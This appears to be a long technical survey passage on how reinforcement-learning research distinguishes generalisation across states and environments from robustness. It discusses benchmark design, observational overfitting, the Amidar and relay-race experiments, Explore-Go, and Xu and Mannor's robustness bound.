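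Conversely, we can split one environment into many. A simulator produces its random events from a seed, so fixing the seed removes the randomness. Irpan and Song describe a study of simulated robots in which only the starting position is random and each seed counts as a separate MDP. An agent that fails on new seeds has then failed to generalise across environments, even though only the starting position has changed.

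Kirk and colleagues treat a Procgen seed as a context, but they don't treat every random seed as one, because in the real world nobody can choose how chance events turn out. The mathematics permits either choice in both cases, so the choice depends on what the experimenter wants to control. Irpan and Song concede that the line between randomness within one MDP and differences between MDPs "may be subjective".

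### Does the observation settle the best action?

It is more useful to ask whether the agent's observation determines the best action than to ask how many environments there are. If it does, a single rule that maps observations to actions can be optimal in every variant, and the agent must extend that rule to observations it has not met. Otherwise, the agent must either find out which variant it is in or accept a compromise between variants.

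| What changes | Does the best action change? | Does the observation settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wall colour | No | Yes |
| Layout, all of it visible | Yes | Yes |
| Layout, partly out of view | Yes | Not always |
| Friction, not shown to the agent | Yes | No |

A new wall colour produces images the agent has never received, but the right move is the same as before. A new layout calls for different moves, and if the whole layout is on the screen, the agent has the information it needs to choose them. Bertoin and Rachelson's description works well in both cases, but less well in a maze where the agent sees only the nearby squares. Two mazes can look identical at a junction even though the exit is left in one and right in the other, as with the two doors in the previous section.

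Hidden friction is the clearest case of a real difference between environments. A car travelling at 20 metres per second needs about 29 metres to stop when the coefficient of friction is 0.7, and about 58 metres when it is 0.35. Suppose an obstacle is 60 metres ahead, and the agent driving the car should arrive quickly but must not crash. If the agent observes only its speed and its distance to the obstacle, it cannot tell the two roads apart. Yet it should keep going for now on the road with more grip and brake almost immediately on the slippery one. No rule based only on speed and distance can be best on both roads, however much the agent trains.

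The answer depends on what the agent observes as well as on what varies. If we add a friction reading to the car's observation, friction becomes like a visible layout. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts a policy that observes only the state with one that also observes the context. It argues that agents that learn with the context can act optimally in every environment, not just in the average case. This holds for the car if training has taught it to use the reading, including at friction values it has not encountered.

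The question is also about which policies are possible, not which ones an agent will learn. In the otter example from Ghosh and colleagues, the map determines where to go, but the robot may misread it. They also prove that a policy can be optimal in most of the environments consistent with the training data and still do badly at test time, because its losses in the remaining environments may be very large.

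### The principle of unchanged optimality

Irpan and Song turned a similar idea into a rule for designing benchmarks, which they call the *principle of unchanged optimality*. Under this rule, a benchmark for generalisation should have at least one policy that is optimal in all of its training, validation and test environments.

In supervised learning, we can assume that some function gives the right answer for every input, because a photograph cannot have both "dog" and "cat" as its correct label. The practical problem is to find that function. In reinforcement learning, two environments can require different actions for the same observation, so such a function may not exist.

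When that happens, test scores become hard to interpret. Suppose a benchmark includes both of the roads above and hides the friction from the agent. An agent that always brakes 58 metres from an obstacle never crashes, but it wastes time on the road with more grip. It scores below the best possible there, even if it has learned the best compromise available. A reader who saw only the score could not tell whether the agent had generalised poorly or whether no policy could do well on both roads.

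Irpan and Song add that the training set itself can be misleading. With few training environments, learning can settle on policies that suit some of them but not the others. As the number grows, it moves towards a compromise that may perform poorly. The best policy for the training set is then no longer the one the researcher wants, and the benchmark becomes closer to a test of memorisation.

The principle excludes tests in which gravity, friction or other physical properties change in ways the agent can't detect. It also excludes tests in which the goal changes and nothing indicates the current one. Kirk and colleagues note that this makes benchmarks with varying rewards harder to design, because the designer has to decide how to tell the agent what the reward is.

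These exclusions remove many of the cases that the theory of robust MDPs is meant to address, since a robust policy matters most when the agent cannot identify its environment. Irpan and Song accept that a policy with the best average may be good enough in practice "if the aim is to learn a robust policy". So the principle is sound for benchmarks meant to isolate generalisation, but a poor guide to what to test before deployment. For example, a robot that will work on floors of unknown friction needs to be tested on such floors, even if no single policy is optimal on all of them.

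Irpan and Song suggest two ways to restore the principle. The designer can add the hidden parameter to the observation, or let the policy infer the parameter from the history of states and actions. Many Atari agents, for example, receive the last four frames.

Using the history only partly solves the problem, because an agent has no history at its first choice, as in the two-door room. It works well when the information arrives before the agent needs it, or when the agent can get it with little loss. For example, a car can estimate the friction by braking gently for a moment while the road is clear, and lose very little time.

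Most benchmarks vary things that the agent can often observe. Kirk and colleagues surveyed 55 environments for testing generalisation. The starting states vary in 76% of them and the appearance in 53%, compared with 36% for the reward and 35% for the transition rule. Only one varies the transition rule alone. Layouts and appearance, they explain, are usually easier to program than adjustable physics. As a result, much of the evidence comes from cases where the one-environment and many-environment descriptions both fit.

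### Relying on the scenery

Even when the observation determines the best action, an agent may not learn a policy that chooses it. A screen image contains far more information than the agent needs, and some of the excess may correlate with reward during training. Song and colleagues call reliance on such features *observational overfitting*.

In their model, the underlying states, transitions and rewards never change. Only the function that turns a state into an observation does:

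$$\phi_\theta(s) = h\big(f(s),\, g_\theta(s)\big).$$

Here $f(s)$ is the part that looks the same in every variant, such as the character and the monsters. The scenery, $g_\theta(s)$, changes from one variant $\theta$ to another, and $h$ combines the two into an image. The scenery also depends on the state $s$, so within one variant it is a clue to the state. In a side-scrolling game, for example, the clouds move backwards as the character moves forwards, so their position shows how far the character has come.

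A linear version shows how the agent can go wrong. Let the best action be $a = Ps$ for some matrix $P$. The agent receives two encodings of the state, $W_c s$ and $W_\theta s$, and only $W_c$ stays the same in every variant. Both matrices preserve all the information in $s$, so that $W_c^\top W_c = W_\theta^\top W_\theta = I$. For any number $\alpha$, consider the policy

$$a = \alpha P W_c^\top (W_c s) + (1-\alpha) P W_\theta^\top (W_\theta s).$$

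In variant $\theta$ both terms decode the state correctly, and the action is $\alpha Ps + (1-\alpha)Ps = Ps$. An agent that trains only on this variant gets a perfect score with any value of $\alpha$, so training does not favour the reliable encoding. In a new variant $\theta'$, the second term becomes $(1-\alpha) P W_\theta^\top W_{\theta'} s$, which is generally wrong, so only the policy with $\alpha = 1$ is sure to act correctly. When Song and colleagues increased the size of the scenery in simulations of this kind, the generalisation gap grew roughly with the square root of that size.

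Song and colleagues also found evidence in a real game, *Sonic the Hedgehog*. They trained agents on 47 levels, rewarding them for moving to the right, and then tested them on 11 new levels. They made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. The maps highlighted the score and timer display in the corner, along with clouds and background textures. The timer is a good guide to progress when the agent plays the same level in the same way each time, but it does not show what lies ahead on a new level.

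A saliency map alone does not prove that a feature harms performance, so two further experiments tested the effect of the score and timer display. In the first, an agent that could see only the display still reached a training reward of 5,000, the level at which training was stopped for the ordinary agents. This proves that the display contains enough information to succeed in training, though not that an agent with the full image relies on it. In the second, the display was covered with a black rectangle during training. The average reward on new levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation of 40 between runs.

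The best evidence that the display was doing harm is that covering it improved results. The improvement was only about 10%, however, so the display was probably a small part of the problem. The clouds and textures were still on the screen, and new levels also had new layouts, which may both have contributed.

Song and colleagues tested how well three networks could memorise by showing them only the scenery from a simple control problem. The smallest network learned 30 variants but not 50, the middle one learned two but not five, and the largest could not learn two. On new CoinRun levels, the largest network scored best and the smallest worst. A larger network therefore isn't necessarily more prone to this kind of overfitting.

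Observational overfitting is one reason the problem goes by both names. Song and colleagues treat each change of scenery as a new MDP, while Bertoin and Rachelson use the same term for a failure to generalise across the states of a single MDP. The ideal solution also supports both kinds of claim. A policy that ignores $g_\theta$ has the same return under every scenery, so its average and worst-case returns are equal. The $\mathrm{Rad}_m$ term in the bound above is zero for a set of such policies.

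This equality holds only if nothing but the scenery changes and the policy ignores the scenery completely. The return can still be low, since a character that never moves is also unaffected by the clouds.

### How the vocabulary grew

According to Kirk and colleagues, "generalisation" in reinforcement learning historically meant coping with new states, or new state-action pairs, within one MDP. They instead use it to mean performance in environments outside the training set. A year later, Lyle described this newer meaning as the one used in most standard formulations. The 2024 overview *Reinforcement Learning* (a different work from the 1996 survey of that name) calls both kinds of generalisation important.

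In the theory of robust MDPs, "robust" refers to the worst case. Kirk and colleagues describe robust reinforcement learning in the same way and class it as a sub-problem of generalisation, but Bertoin and Rachelson call the two unrelated. Many authors also use "robust" more broadly and informally, for any agent that copes well with change. Kirk and colleagues do this too when they suggest that an algorithm with a small generalisation gap "may be more robust".

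Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define one word by means of the other. They describe the goal of generalisation as "robustness to a potential distribution" of environments and of samples from them. The quantity they want to maximise is an average,

$$\eta_{p(\Theta)}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\Theta \sim p(\Theta)}\big[\eta_\Theta(\pi)\big],$$

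where $\eta_\Theta(\pi)$ is the expected return with environmental parameters $\Theta$, such as a robot's mass. To measure what they call the robustness of a trained model, they take the same average over a test distribution that differs from the training one. Neither quantity sets a minimum for any single environment.

Their definition spread, and Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues (2022) repeat it when reviewing earlier work in *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning*. They then describe poor generalisation as a failure to cope with either new states or changed transitions. The paper, which Rachelson also co-wrote, cites the one in which he and Bertoin had insisted on keeping these problems apart.

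Papers also use the more specialised term "domain generalisation" in different ways. Bertoin and Rachelson use it for the average problem in general, while Kirk and colleagues use it only when the training and test environments come from different distributions. Procgen's training and test levels come from the same distribution, so a good result on its test levels does not show domain generalisation in Kirk and colleagues' sense.

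The formula for the generalisation gap does not separate the two claims. In Lyle's account, the test environment may differ from the training environment only in its starting states, or it may have different observations, transitions or rewards. A gap of 2 could therefore come from a robot starting in new positions or from one on a new floor. The gap is also a difference between averages, so it cannot show whether the agent fails in a single environment.

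### Remedies that earn both labels

Researchers often use the same methods to pursue generalisation and robustness. One is data augmentation, which alters the training observations, for example by cropping them or changing their colours. Lyle cites work that uses it to improve both generalisation and robustness to disturbed inputs. Another is to vary the training environments. Bertoin and colleagues call this a first practical way to induce generalisation, whereas Ghosh and colleagues place it among methods that seek robust policies.

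Generalisation and robustness are easy to confuse because the same training can improve both. If the walls change colour at random during training, colour stops being a useful clue and the agent has to rely on something else. This can raise both its average score over new colours and its score on the worst colour. But the two improvements need separate tests, and neither improvement shows that the agent can handle a change that the training did not include, such as a change in friction.

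*Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) describes a form of augmentation that does apply to physics. The method estimates how the next state and the reward respond to a small change in the context, then extends that trend in a straight line to create artificial data for nearby contexts. The paper's listed contributions include better generalisation outside the training distribution from the method, and "more robust policy learning" from the data it generates. Straight-line estimates are most reliable close to the training context, so even a large improvement there would not establish a guarantee over a wide range of contexts.

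Other researchers propose robustness as a route to generalisation. Xie and Zhang (2025), in *A Dual-Agent Adversarial Framework for Robust Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train two agents together. Each tries to keep its own policy stable when the internal representation of a state changes, while making such changes as disruptive as possible for the other. They report that this raises average scores on Procgen, and they support the approach with a theorem:

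$$\zeta(\pi) \ge \eta(\pi) - \frac{2 r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,(1 - M).$$

Here $\zeta$ is the average return over all levels, $\eta$ is the average over the training levels, $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a reward, and $M$ is the probability that a randomly drawn level is one of the training levels.

The theorem gives almost no support for Xie and Zhang's method in the setting they test. Procgen's training levels are a tiny fraction of all its levels, so $M$ is practically zero. Returns always lie between $-r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ and $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so the bound then guarantees little more than the lowest possible return. The evidence for their method is the Procgen scores, which are averages and do not test robustness in the strict sense.

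### Do recent papers still mix the terms?

Papers from 2025 and 2026 still confuse generalisation and robustness, including some that carefully report what they measured. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Chen, 2026) presents PATH, a method that trains an agent on gradually harder environments. The paper reports robustness and generalisation separately, but both figures are averages. In the table, "normalised return" rescales the walking scores so that a return of −100 becomes 0 and a return of 300 becomes 1.

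| Task | Name of the test | Test environments | PATH | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | Robustness | 10 hand-made mazes | 98% solved | about 80% solved |
| Mazes | Generalisation | 1,000 random mazes | 99.4% solved | 97.7% solved |
| Two-legged walking | Robustness | 128 fixed terrains in each of 5 classes | about 0.9 normalised return | below 0.6 |
| Two-legged walking | Generalisation | 1,000 random terrains | 0.36 normalised return | 0.30 |

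The two tests differ in how Liu and Chen chose the environments. The hand-made mazes are meant to be hard, which makes them a useful addition to the random ones. But an average of 98% over ten mazes could still include a success rate of only 80% on one of them. In the walking task, the robustness test was the easier of the two. The agent scored much higher on it than on the random set, because most of the random terrains were too hard for the agent.

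*What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) uses both "generalization" and "robustness" for one experiment. The researchers moved objects away from their usual positions and measured how often a robot still completed its task. The term is "position generalization" in the section's heading and "state-shift robustness" in its opening sentence. On one task, a policy trained with reinforcement learning succeeded 52.7% of the time after a 5-centimetre shift and 14.0% after a 10-centimetre shift. The physics and the goal were unchanged, so this is a test of generalisation across states. The success rates are averages at each distance, so they do not show how the robot did at the worst position.

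*Reliable Policy Iteration* (2025) applies both words to a learning algorithm instead of a trained agent. The researchers tuned the algorithm's settings on two standard balancing tasks, then halved or doubled gravity, the mass of the cart or the mass of the pole, and ran the algorithm again with the same settings. Its advantages over rival algorithms largely persisted, which the paper describes as "practical robustness for generalization". This is useful to someone who wants to avoid retuning the algorithm for each new machine, but it does not show whether an agent that learned to balance one pole could balance a heavier one without further training.

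## What shows that an agent generalises across the states of one environment?

To test whether an agent generalises across the states of one environment, a researcher freezes the agent, places it in states it has not visited, and measures its return. In practice, it is hard to find such states and to know what return a good agent would have earned from them, even though this ought to be the easiest kind of generalisation to test, since the rules stay the same.

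### Why held-out data is not enough

The method closest to supervised learning is to train the agent on part of the experience collected in training and check its decisions on the rest. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object that this tests only how well the agent uses data it already has, and ignores the exploration that determined what the data contained.

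The CoinRun agent that keeps falling into the first chasm could choose sensible actions on every held-out image and still fail at everything beyond the chasm, because the held-out images come from the same part of the level as the training images. Successive images are also nearly identical, so most held-out images closely match one in the training data.

New episodes run with the trained agent cover only the states its own policy leads it to, so they do not show whether it generalises to the environment's other states.

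### Three kinds of state

Witty and colleagues therefore set the training data aside and sort states by which policies can reach them from the training start:

| Kind of state | Which policies reach it | Name for good performance there |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | The trained agent's own policy | Repetition |
| Off-policy | Some other policy, but not the agent's | Interpolation |
| Unreachable | None | Extrapolation |

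To "reach" a state here means to encounter it with more than some very small probability. An unreachable state must still be a valid state of the environment, meaning that the transition rule gives a next state for it, so a screen of random pixels doesn't count.

Good performance has two parts. Let $v_\pi(s)$ be the return the agent actually gets from state $s$ on average, $\hat v(s)$ its own estimate of that return, and $v^*(s)$ the best return obtainable. Repetition requires, for every on-policy state,

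$$|\hat v(s) - v_\pi(s)| < \delta \quad\text{and}\quad v^*(s) - v_\pi(s) < \beta,$$

where $\delta$ and $\beta$ are small numbers. The agent must predict its return accurately, and the return must be close to the best possible. Interpolation and extrapolation make the same two demands of $q(s,a)$, the return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on, and they make them for every action. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate then loses less than $2\delta + \beta$ by its choice.

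These conditions must hold for every state in the set, so in form they are closer to robustness than to statistical generalisation. Witty and colleagues report their experimental results as averages, and an average cannot show that an agent meets the conditions in every state.

They illustrate the three kinds of state with a small grid. The agent starts at a fixed square and moves one column to the right at each step, either straight or diagonally, until it reaches a goal worth 1 point. Because it can never move left, it can never visit the upper left corner, although an agent placed there could still reach the goal. Suppose the agent is a lookup table with a separate entry for each state and no way to apply what it learns in one state to another. If it visits every reachable square often enough, its entries for those squares all become correct. It then passes the tests of repetition and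 interpolation, although most people would not say that it generalises. Only the test of extrapolation reveals this failure, because the entries for the upper left corner are still blank.

The example shows that an agent may already have visited an off-policy state in training, either under an earlier version of its policy or after a random move. Witty and colleagues add that an outside evaluator often cannot check this, because they have no access to the training episodes. An unreachable state is certain to be new. Off-policy tests can still be useful, however. In a game with far more states than the agent can visit, a lookup table would also fail off-policy tests, and a developer who keeps the training records can pick out the states that the agent missed.

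### The Amidar experiment

Witty and colleagues applied the scheme to Amidar, an Atari game similar to Pac-Man. The player moves along a grid of lines and earns reward the first time it covers each line segment. Five enemies patrol the grid along fixed tracks, and touching one ends the episode. The researchers built a copy of the game, Intervenidar, in which they could directly change the positions of the player, the enemies and the 88 line segments.

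Their baseline agent was a DQN with the best network design and training refinements of the time. Its training reward levelled off after about 50 million actions. They also saved copies of the agent after 10, 20, 30 and 40 million actions, trained two agents that began every training episode with 30 or 50 random actions, and trained three agents with smaller networks.

The researchers obtained off-policy states in three ways. For *human starts*, four people played 30 games each, and the researchers took states at nine points, from step 100 to step 900, in each of 75 long games. For *agent swaps*, the agent took over partway through a game begun by a differently trained agent. In the third method, the agent played normally for a while, made 10 or 20 random moves, and then resumed normal play.

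For unreachable states they made one of five changes to the board before play began. They also trained a benchmark agent on each changed condition, to find out what reward was achievable there:

| Change to the opening position | Benchmark agent's reward, as a share of the baseline reward |
|---|---|
| Add one vertical line segment | 94% |
| Start the player at a random safe position | 90% |
| Fill in one to four segments | 77% |
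| Move one enemy up to 20 steps along its track | 74% |
| Remove one to four enemies | 14% |

The baseline agent did badly when the starting state was changed. In one example, filling in a single segment before the start cut its reward by a factor of ten, even though the change, if anything, brought the player closer to completing the level. The agent did worst when segments were already filled or the player started somewhere new. It mostly stood still, and often died without covering a single segment.

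The agent's value estimates were also wrong. In the normal game the errors were small and went in both directions, but in off-policy and unreachable states the agent always overestimated its return. The overestimates were larger for unreachable states, and conditions with larger overestimates had lower rewards. Witty and colleagues also measured how far the network's internal representations of these states were from those of the training data, a method the next section examines.

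The benchmark agents help to separate poor generalisation from difficulty. An agent that trained on boards with filled segments averaged 77% of the baseline reward, so difficulty cannot explain a fall to a tenth. But each benchmark gives only a lower limit on the achievable reward. Removing enemies should make the game easier, yet the agent that trained without them earned only 14%. That training run probably went wrong, so its score doesn't show how hard the condition is. The off-policy tests had no benchmark. This matters because a game that a person has already played for 900 steps has fewer segments left to cover, so even a perfect agent would earn less from that point.

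More varied experience helped most. The agent trained with 50 random opening actions beat the baseline in every condition, and earned almost twice as much as the baseline on the human starts and on all five changed boards. When an enemy had moved along its track, it earned almost as much as the agent trained on that change. Smaller networks and early stopping also helped somewhat, although early stopping lowered the reward in the normal game.

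Witty and colleagues count all five changes as new states of one environment. Two of them, filling segments and moving the player, fit that description easily because they happen in normal play. An added segment or a missing enemy lasts the whole episode, so under Kirk and colleagues' definition it could equally be a context that selects a new environment. Witty and colleagues count a change as a new environment only if it alters the transition rule. When they gave the enemies a new movement rule, they called it transfer learning and retrained part of each network before testing it. The agents that had trained with random opening actions did not consistently do better on that test.

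Testing one algorithm on one game can prove that an agent with a high score can still fail in very similar states, but it can't show how common such failures are. Amidar may be an extreme case, because its fixed start and lack of randomness reward memorisation. *Measuring and characterizing generalization in deep reinforcement learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2021), the journal version of the work, limits its conclusions to deep Q-networks.

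### Agents that take over from strangers

Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers*, tried agent swaps on a much larger scale than the Amidar study. They trained 160 agents, ten for each combination of four algorithms and four simulated robots. Each agent took over from the others in the middle of a run. The researchers recorded 200 runs by the first agent, kept the 100 with the highest return, and took five states from each. The second agent started from these states and failed if the robot fell before completing a set number of further steps.

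This design accounts for the difficulty of the states. The first agent can continue from its own states, and its failure rate shows that a competent policy exists for them. The table gives the results for PPO and for SAC, another standard algorithm, which encourages an agent to vary its behaviour. In every case, the two agents trained with the same algorithm and differed only in their random seeds.

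| Robot | SAC, own states | SAC, another SAC agent's states | PPO, own states | PPO, another PPO agent's states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 0.9% failed | 38.0% | 3.9% | 81.6% |
| Walker (two legs) | 0.8% | 26.9% | 0.0% | 70.1% |
| Hopper (one leg) | 0.4% | 32.6% | 0.9% | 56.5% |
| Ant (four legs) | 0.6% | 2.7% | 1.0% | 3.5% |

So the weakness also occurs outside Amidar and deep Q-networks. Lan and colleagues watched the humanoid runs and found that each agent kept its balance by holding the upper body in its own posture. An agent that took over from another had to move the robot out of an unfamiliar posture without toppling it. The ant is hard to topple, so the agents' low failure rates with it are weaker evidence of a general skill.

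Some of the agents tested had been trained to withstand small disturbances to their observations, which is a form of robustness training. On the humanoid, these agents failed in 63% of the states that came from PPO agents, compared with 82% for ordinary PPO agents. Learning to tolerate small observation errors evidently gives an agent only limited help in a posture it has never had to correct.

The SAC agents' value estimates were somewhat predictive of failure. On states from other SAC humanoids, the estimate averaged 103 where the agent went on to fall and 305 where it did not, compared with 590 on the agent's own states. But individual estimates varied so widely that an operator who used a cut-off on them to predict falls would misjudge many states.

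Lan and colleagues then trained SAC with some episodes starting from states the agent had visited earlier in training. In most settings, this cut the failure rate on other agents' states to less than a third of what it had been, without reducing ordinary performance. The method requires a simulator that can restart from any recorded state, which a physical robot cannot do.

### Separate seeds for training and testing

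A simpler approach is to vary the starting state by random seed and hold out some seeds for testing. In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) argue that memorisation is inevitable with one fixed seed and enough training. They trained agents on 1 to 100 seeds and tested them on 100 others.

In Thrower, a simulated arm throws a ball at a target whose position depends on the seed. Scores are negative, and closer to zero is better:

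| Training seeds | Average score on 100 test seeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | −101.1 |
| 2 | −74.6 |
| 5 | −52.8 |
| 10 | −53.7 |
| 100 | −49.7 |

Five seeds were nearly enough here, but the number needed depends heavily on the task. When the field held five target boxes and the agent was told which one to hit, 100 seeds no longer closed the gap between training and test scores. Agents that balanced a pole using four numbers describing its position and speed showed no gap, but agents that used images did. In a task where the agent uncovers a photograph or a handwritten digit piece by piece and then names it, a gap remained even after training on 10,000 images.

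To check for memorisation more directly, Zhang and colleagues divided the states into three bands and multiplied the reward in each band by a random number between −1 and 1, which differed from seed to seed. Agents trained on one seed learned the altered reward. Agents trained on 100 seeds could not memorise so many versions, and learned the true reward as long as enough of it remained. A generalisation gap that closes as seeds are added is therefore a sign that the agent can no longer rely on memorisation.

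They also widened the range of Thrower's starting positions at test time, by up to 100 times. The agent with 100 training seeds dropped from −49.7 to −58.9, and the agent with 10 seeds from −53.7 to −70.7. Zhang and colleagues call this "out-of-task" generalisation. The physics had not changed, so in the sense used here this is still generalisation across states, from one distribution of starting states to another.

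The seed sets different things in different environments, so tests on new seeds differ in what they show. In the pole-balancing task, the seed sets the starting position and speed, and an agent may well pass through very similar states while training on other seeds. In Thrower, the seed also places the target, which the agent cannot move. If the target position is new, the agent could not have reached any state in the episode from its training starts. Good results on 100 unseen seeds would therefore rule out a lookup table of memorised states and actions in Thrower, but not in pole balancing.

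### Reachable and unreachable tests side by side

Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023), in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, tested an agent separately on reachable and unreachable states. The agent must find a goal in a grid of four rooms connected by doorways, and it trained on 40 starting states. For the reachable test set, the researchers changed only the agent's position and direction. For the unreachable set, they also moved the doorways to places that never occurred in training.

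A policy that is optimal in every reachable state is certain to succeed on the first set, because no action can take the agent to a state where its policy is not optimal. A lookup table could do this, and in later papers the researchers put "generalise" in quotation marks for such cases. The same policy is not guaranteed to succeed on the second set.

They then varied how long the agent explored during its 500,000 training steps, and repeated each version with 100 random seeds. Longer exploration barely changed the training return, but it raised the return on both the reachable and unreachable sets. The agent improved on the reachable set because it had learned more of the states that appear in the test. That doesn't explain the improvement on the unreachable set, because the agent could never have reached a room with the new doorways, however long it explored.

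Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024) propose in *Explore-Go* that visiting extra states during training helps an agent generalise because those states work like data augmentation. In their example, an agent must reach the centre of a cross from the end of one of its arms. Each of the four training tasks has its own starting arm and background colour. An agent that has learned the shortest path visits only one arm in each colour, so it can choose its direction from colour alone. If it also visits the other arms, it has to move in different directions against the same background, so colour is no longer a reliable clue. An ordinary PPO agent solved all four training tasks but often failed on a white background, which it had never seen. An agent that had visited more states did significantly better.

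Their method, also called Explore-Go, produces this experience as follows:

1. At the start of each training episode, draw a number of steps at random between 0 and a fixed maximum.
2. For that many steps, follow a separate policy that ignores the reward and tries to reach unfamiliar states.
3. Treat the state it arrives at as the start of the episode, and train the agent only on what happens afterwards.

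This closely resembles the random opening actions in the Amidar study, and it also improved performance in unreachable states. It is less reliable in complicated games. On the 16 Procgen games, where the researchers regard every new level as unreachable, it made no clear difference in 11 and seemed to help in three and do slight harm in two. The researchers had only five runs per game, and they suspect that their exploring policy was not finding varied enough states.

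### Why more exploration is not always better

Exploration also brings the agent to states where its value estimates are poor. DQN learns the value of an action partly from its own estimate for the next state, so if the agent rarely follows its policy from that next state, errors can persist and spread. Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, tested whether these errors matter in the four-room grid, with 200 training starts and 200 unreachable test starts. The grid is small enough to calculate the true value of every reachable state, so they could measure the errors exactly.

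When Weltevrede and colleagues added random moves to the data of a DQN agent, its test score rose slightly, but its value estimates became less accurate. A rival method that never stops exploring covered more of the grid than Explore-Go, yet had larger value errors and a lower test score. Explore-Go also did worse when the agent trained on the exploratory steps that it normally discards. These results fit the view that varied data and accurate value estimates both matter, though the researchers acknowledge that they have not fully isolated the two effects. Explore-Go's advantage depends on the task. On two simulated robot tasks, it was small and doubtful when the agent received positions as numbers, and clear in only one of the two when it received images.

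The picture of the four rooms shows everything that affects rewards or transitions, so Weltevrede and colleagues can treat all the layouts as one MDP, in which a new arrangement of doorways is a starting state that can't be reached from the training starts. In fully observed problems like this, testing on unreachable states can be the same experiment as testing on new environments.

Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, varied the data after training instead. They distilled a finished agent, which means they trained new networks to imitate it. In a simple task where a robot arm reaches for a target from different directions, networks that learned from two, four and eight directions all scored about 1.17 on those directions. On new directions they scored 0.39, 0.78 and 1.11 respectively, so the training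 scores did not show how well each network generalised.

In a harder version, the arm's starting pose also varied. The researchers kept the same four training situations but also let the network learn from runs that began in other, randomly chosen poses. The test score rose from 0.39 to 0.49, while the training score fell from 1.20 to 1.14.

In the four-room grid, the original agent, trained with PPO and Explore-Go, averaged 0.92 out of a possible 1 in training and 0.74 on new starts. Ten imitators that learned from varied states, with their outputs averaged, did significantly better on the new starts. Collecting the extra data added about 12% to the number of training steps. Averaging several networks helps in itself, but single imitators also did better with the varied data, so the benefit of variety does not depend on averaging.

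### What a sound test must report

A claim of generalisation across states needs three facts that a score does not supply: how the researchers chose the test states, whether the agent could have reached them in training, and whether the transition rule stayed the same. The tests above differ on all three:

| Test | Source of the test states | Reachable in training? | Transition rule |
|---|---|---|---|
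| Amidar, human starts | Nine moments in each of 75 games | Yes | Same |
| Amidar, filled segments | Random edits to the opening position | No | Same |
| Amidar, new enemy movement | Normal opening position | Not the issue | Changed |
| Robots, relay | The best runs of other agents | Yes | Same |
| Thrower, new seeds | Random target positions | No | Same |
| Four rooms, new position only | Training starts with the agent moved | Yes | Same |

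An average over starting states describes only the kind of states that were chosen. Lan and colleagues kept only the better half of each agent's runs, so their failure rates describe takeovers from a competent agent, not from one already in trouble. States from the same game are also not independent. The 675 human starts in Amidar come from 75 games by four people, so a margin of error that treats them as independent will be too small. A report of the results should also state what a competent agent scores from the same states, measured either by letting the agent that produced them continue or by training one on them.

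If the agent could have reached the test states during training, a good result may reflect experience of those states rather than generalisation, unless the training records show that it never visited them. This may not matter to an operator, since a car that has practised every takeover is as safe as one that can handle takeovers it has not practised. But it matters to anyone who wants to predict what the agent will do in states that nobody could include in training.

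Which claim the result supports depends on the transition rule. Witty and colleagues recommend altering one feature of the state at a time so that the cause of a failure is clear. This requires a simulator that allows such changes and a separate set of runs for each one.

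## Can we tell which inputs a deep network treats as similar?

Testing whether an agent does well in states similar to those it trained on requires a definition of "similar". Distance between pixels is a poor measure. In the Amidar experiment, filling in one line segment changed only a few pixels but cut the agent's reward by a factor of ten, while a new wall colour can change most of an image without changing the best action. A better definition could come from the task, by comparing the rewards and futures available from two states, or from the trained network, by comparing how it responds to them. The agent's behaviour in a new state depends on the network's response, but that is also the hardest of these to measure.

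### A guarantee for nearby samples

Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, turned the intuition about similar inputs into a theorem. They divide the set of all possible samples into $K$ cells before seeing any data. A learning algorithm is $(K, \epsilon)$-robust if, whenever a training sample $s$ shares a cell with any possible sample $z$, the trained predictor's losses on the two differ by at most $\epsilon$:

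$$|l(s) - l(z)| \le \epsilon.$$

The condition covers every $z$ in the cell, including samples that are never drawn, so it resembles a robustness claim in the strict sense. However, it bounds the change in loss, not the loss itself.

If the $n$ training samples are independent draws from one distribution, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the expected loss on a fresh draw differs from the average training loss by at most

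$$\epsilon + M\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln 2 + 2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $M$ is the largest possible loss. The first term covers variation within a cell, because a new sample may have a slightly different loss from its neighbours in the training set. The second covers bad luck in the draw. By chance, some cells will contain a larger share of the training samples than of the whole distribution, and others a smaller share. The square root limits the total of these discrepancies.

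With 100 cells, 10,000 samples, losses between 0 and 1, and 95% confidence, the second term is 0.12. A predictor with a training loss of 0.05 and a within-cell variation of 0.02 would then have an expected loss of at most 0.19.

Larger cells reduce $K$ but raise $\epsilon$. Suppose each sample is a single number between 0 and 1, and the loss changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. With 10,000 samples, the bound is 0.14 for 10 cells, 0.10 for 30 cells and 0.13 for 100 cells. If each sample instead consists of three such numbers, using cells as wide as the 30 that gave the lowest bound requires $30^3 = 27{,}000$ cells. The bound is then greater than 1, which makes it useless, since no loss can exceed 1. With the same number of samples, the bound reaches 1 at about 7,200 cells.

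The problem is far worse for images. Atari agents commonly receive images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 7,056 numbers. Dividing each pixel's range into ten gives $10^{7056}$ cells, so no dataset could be large enough to make the bound informative.

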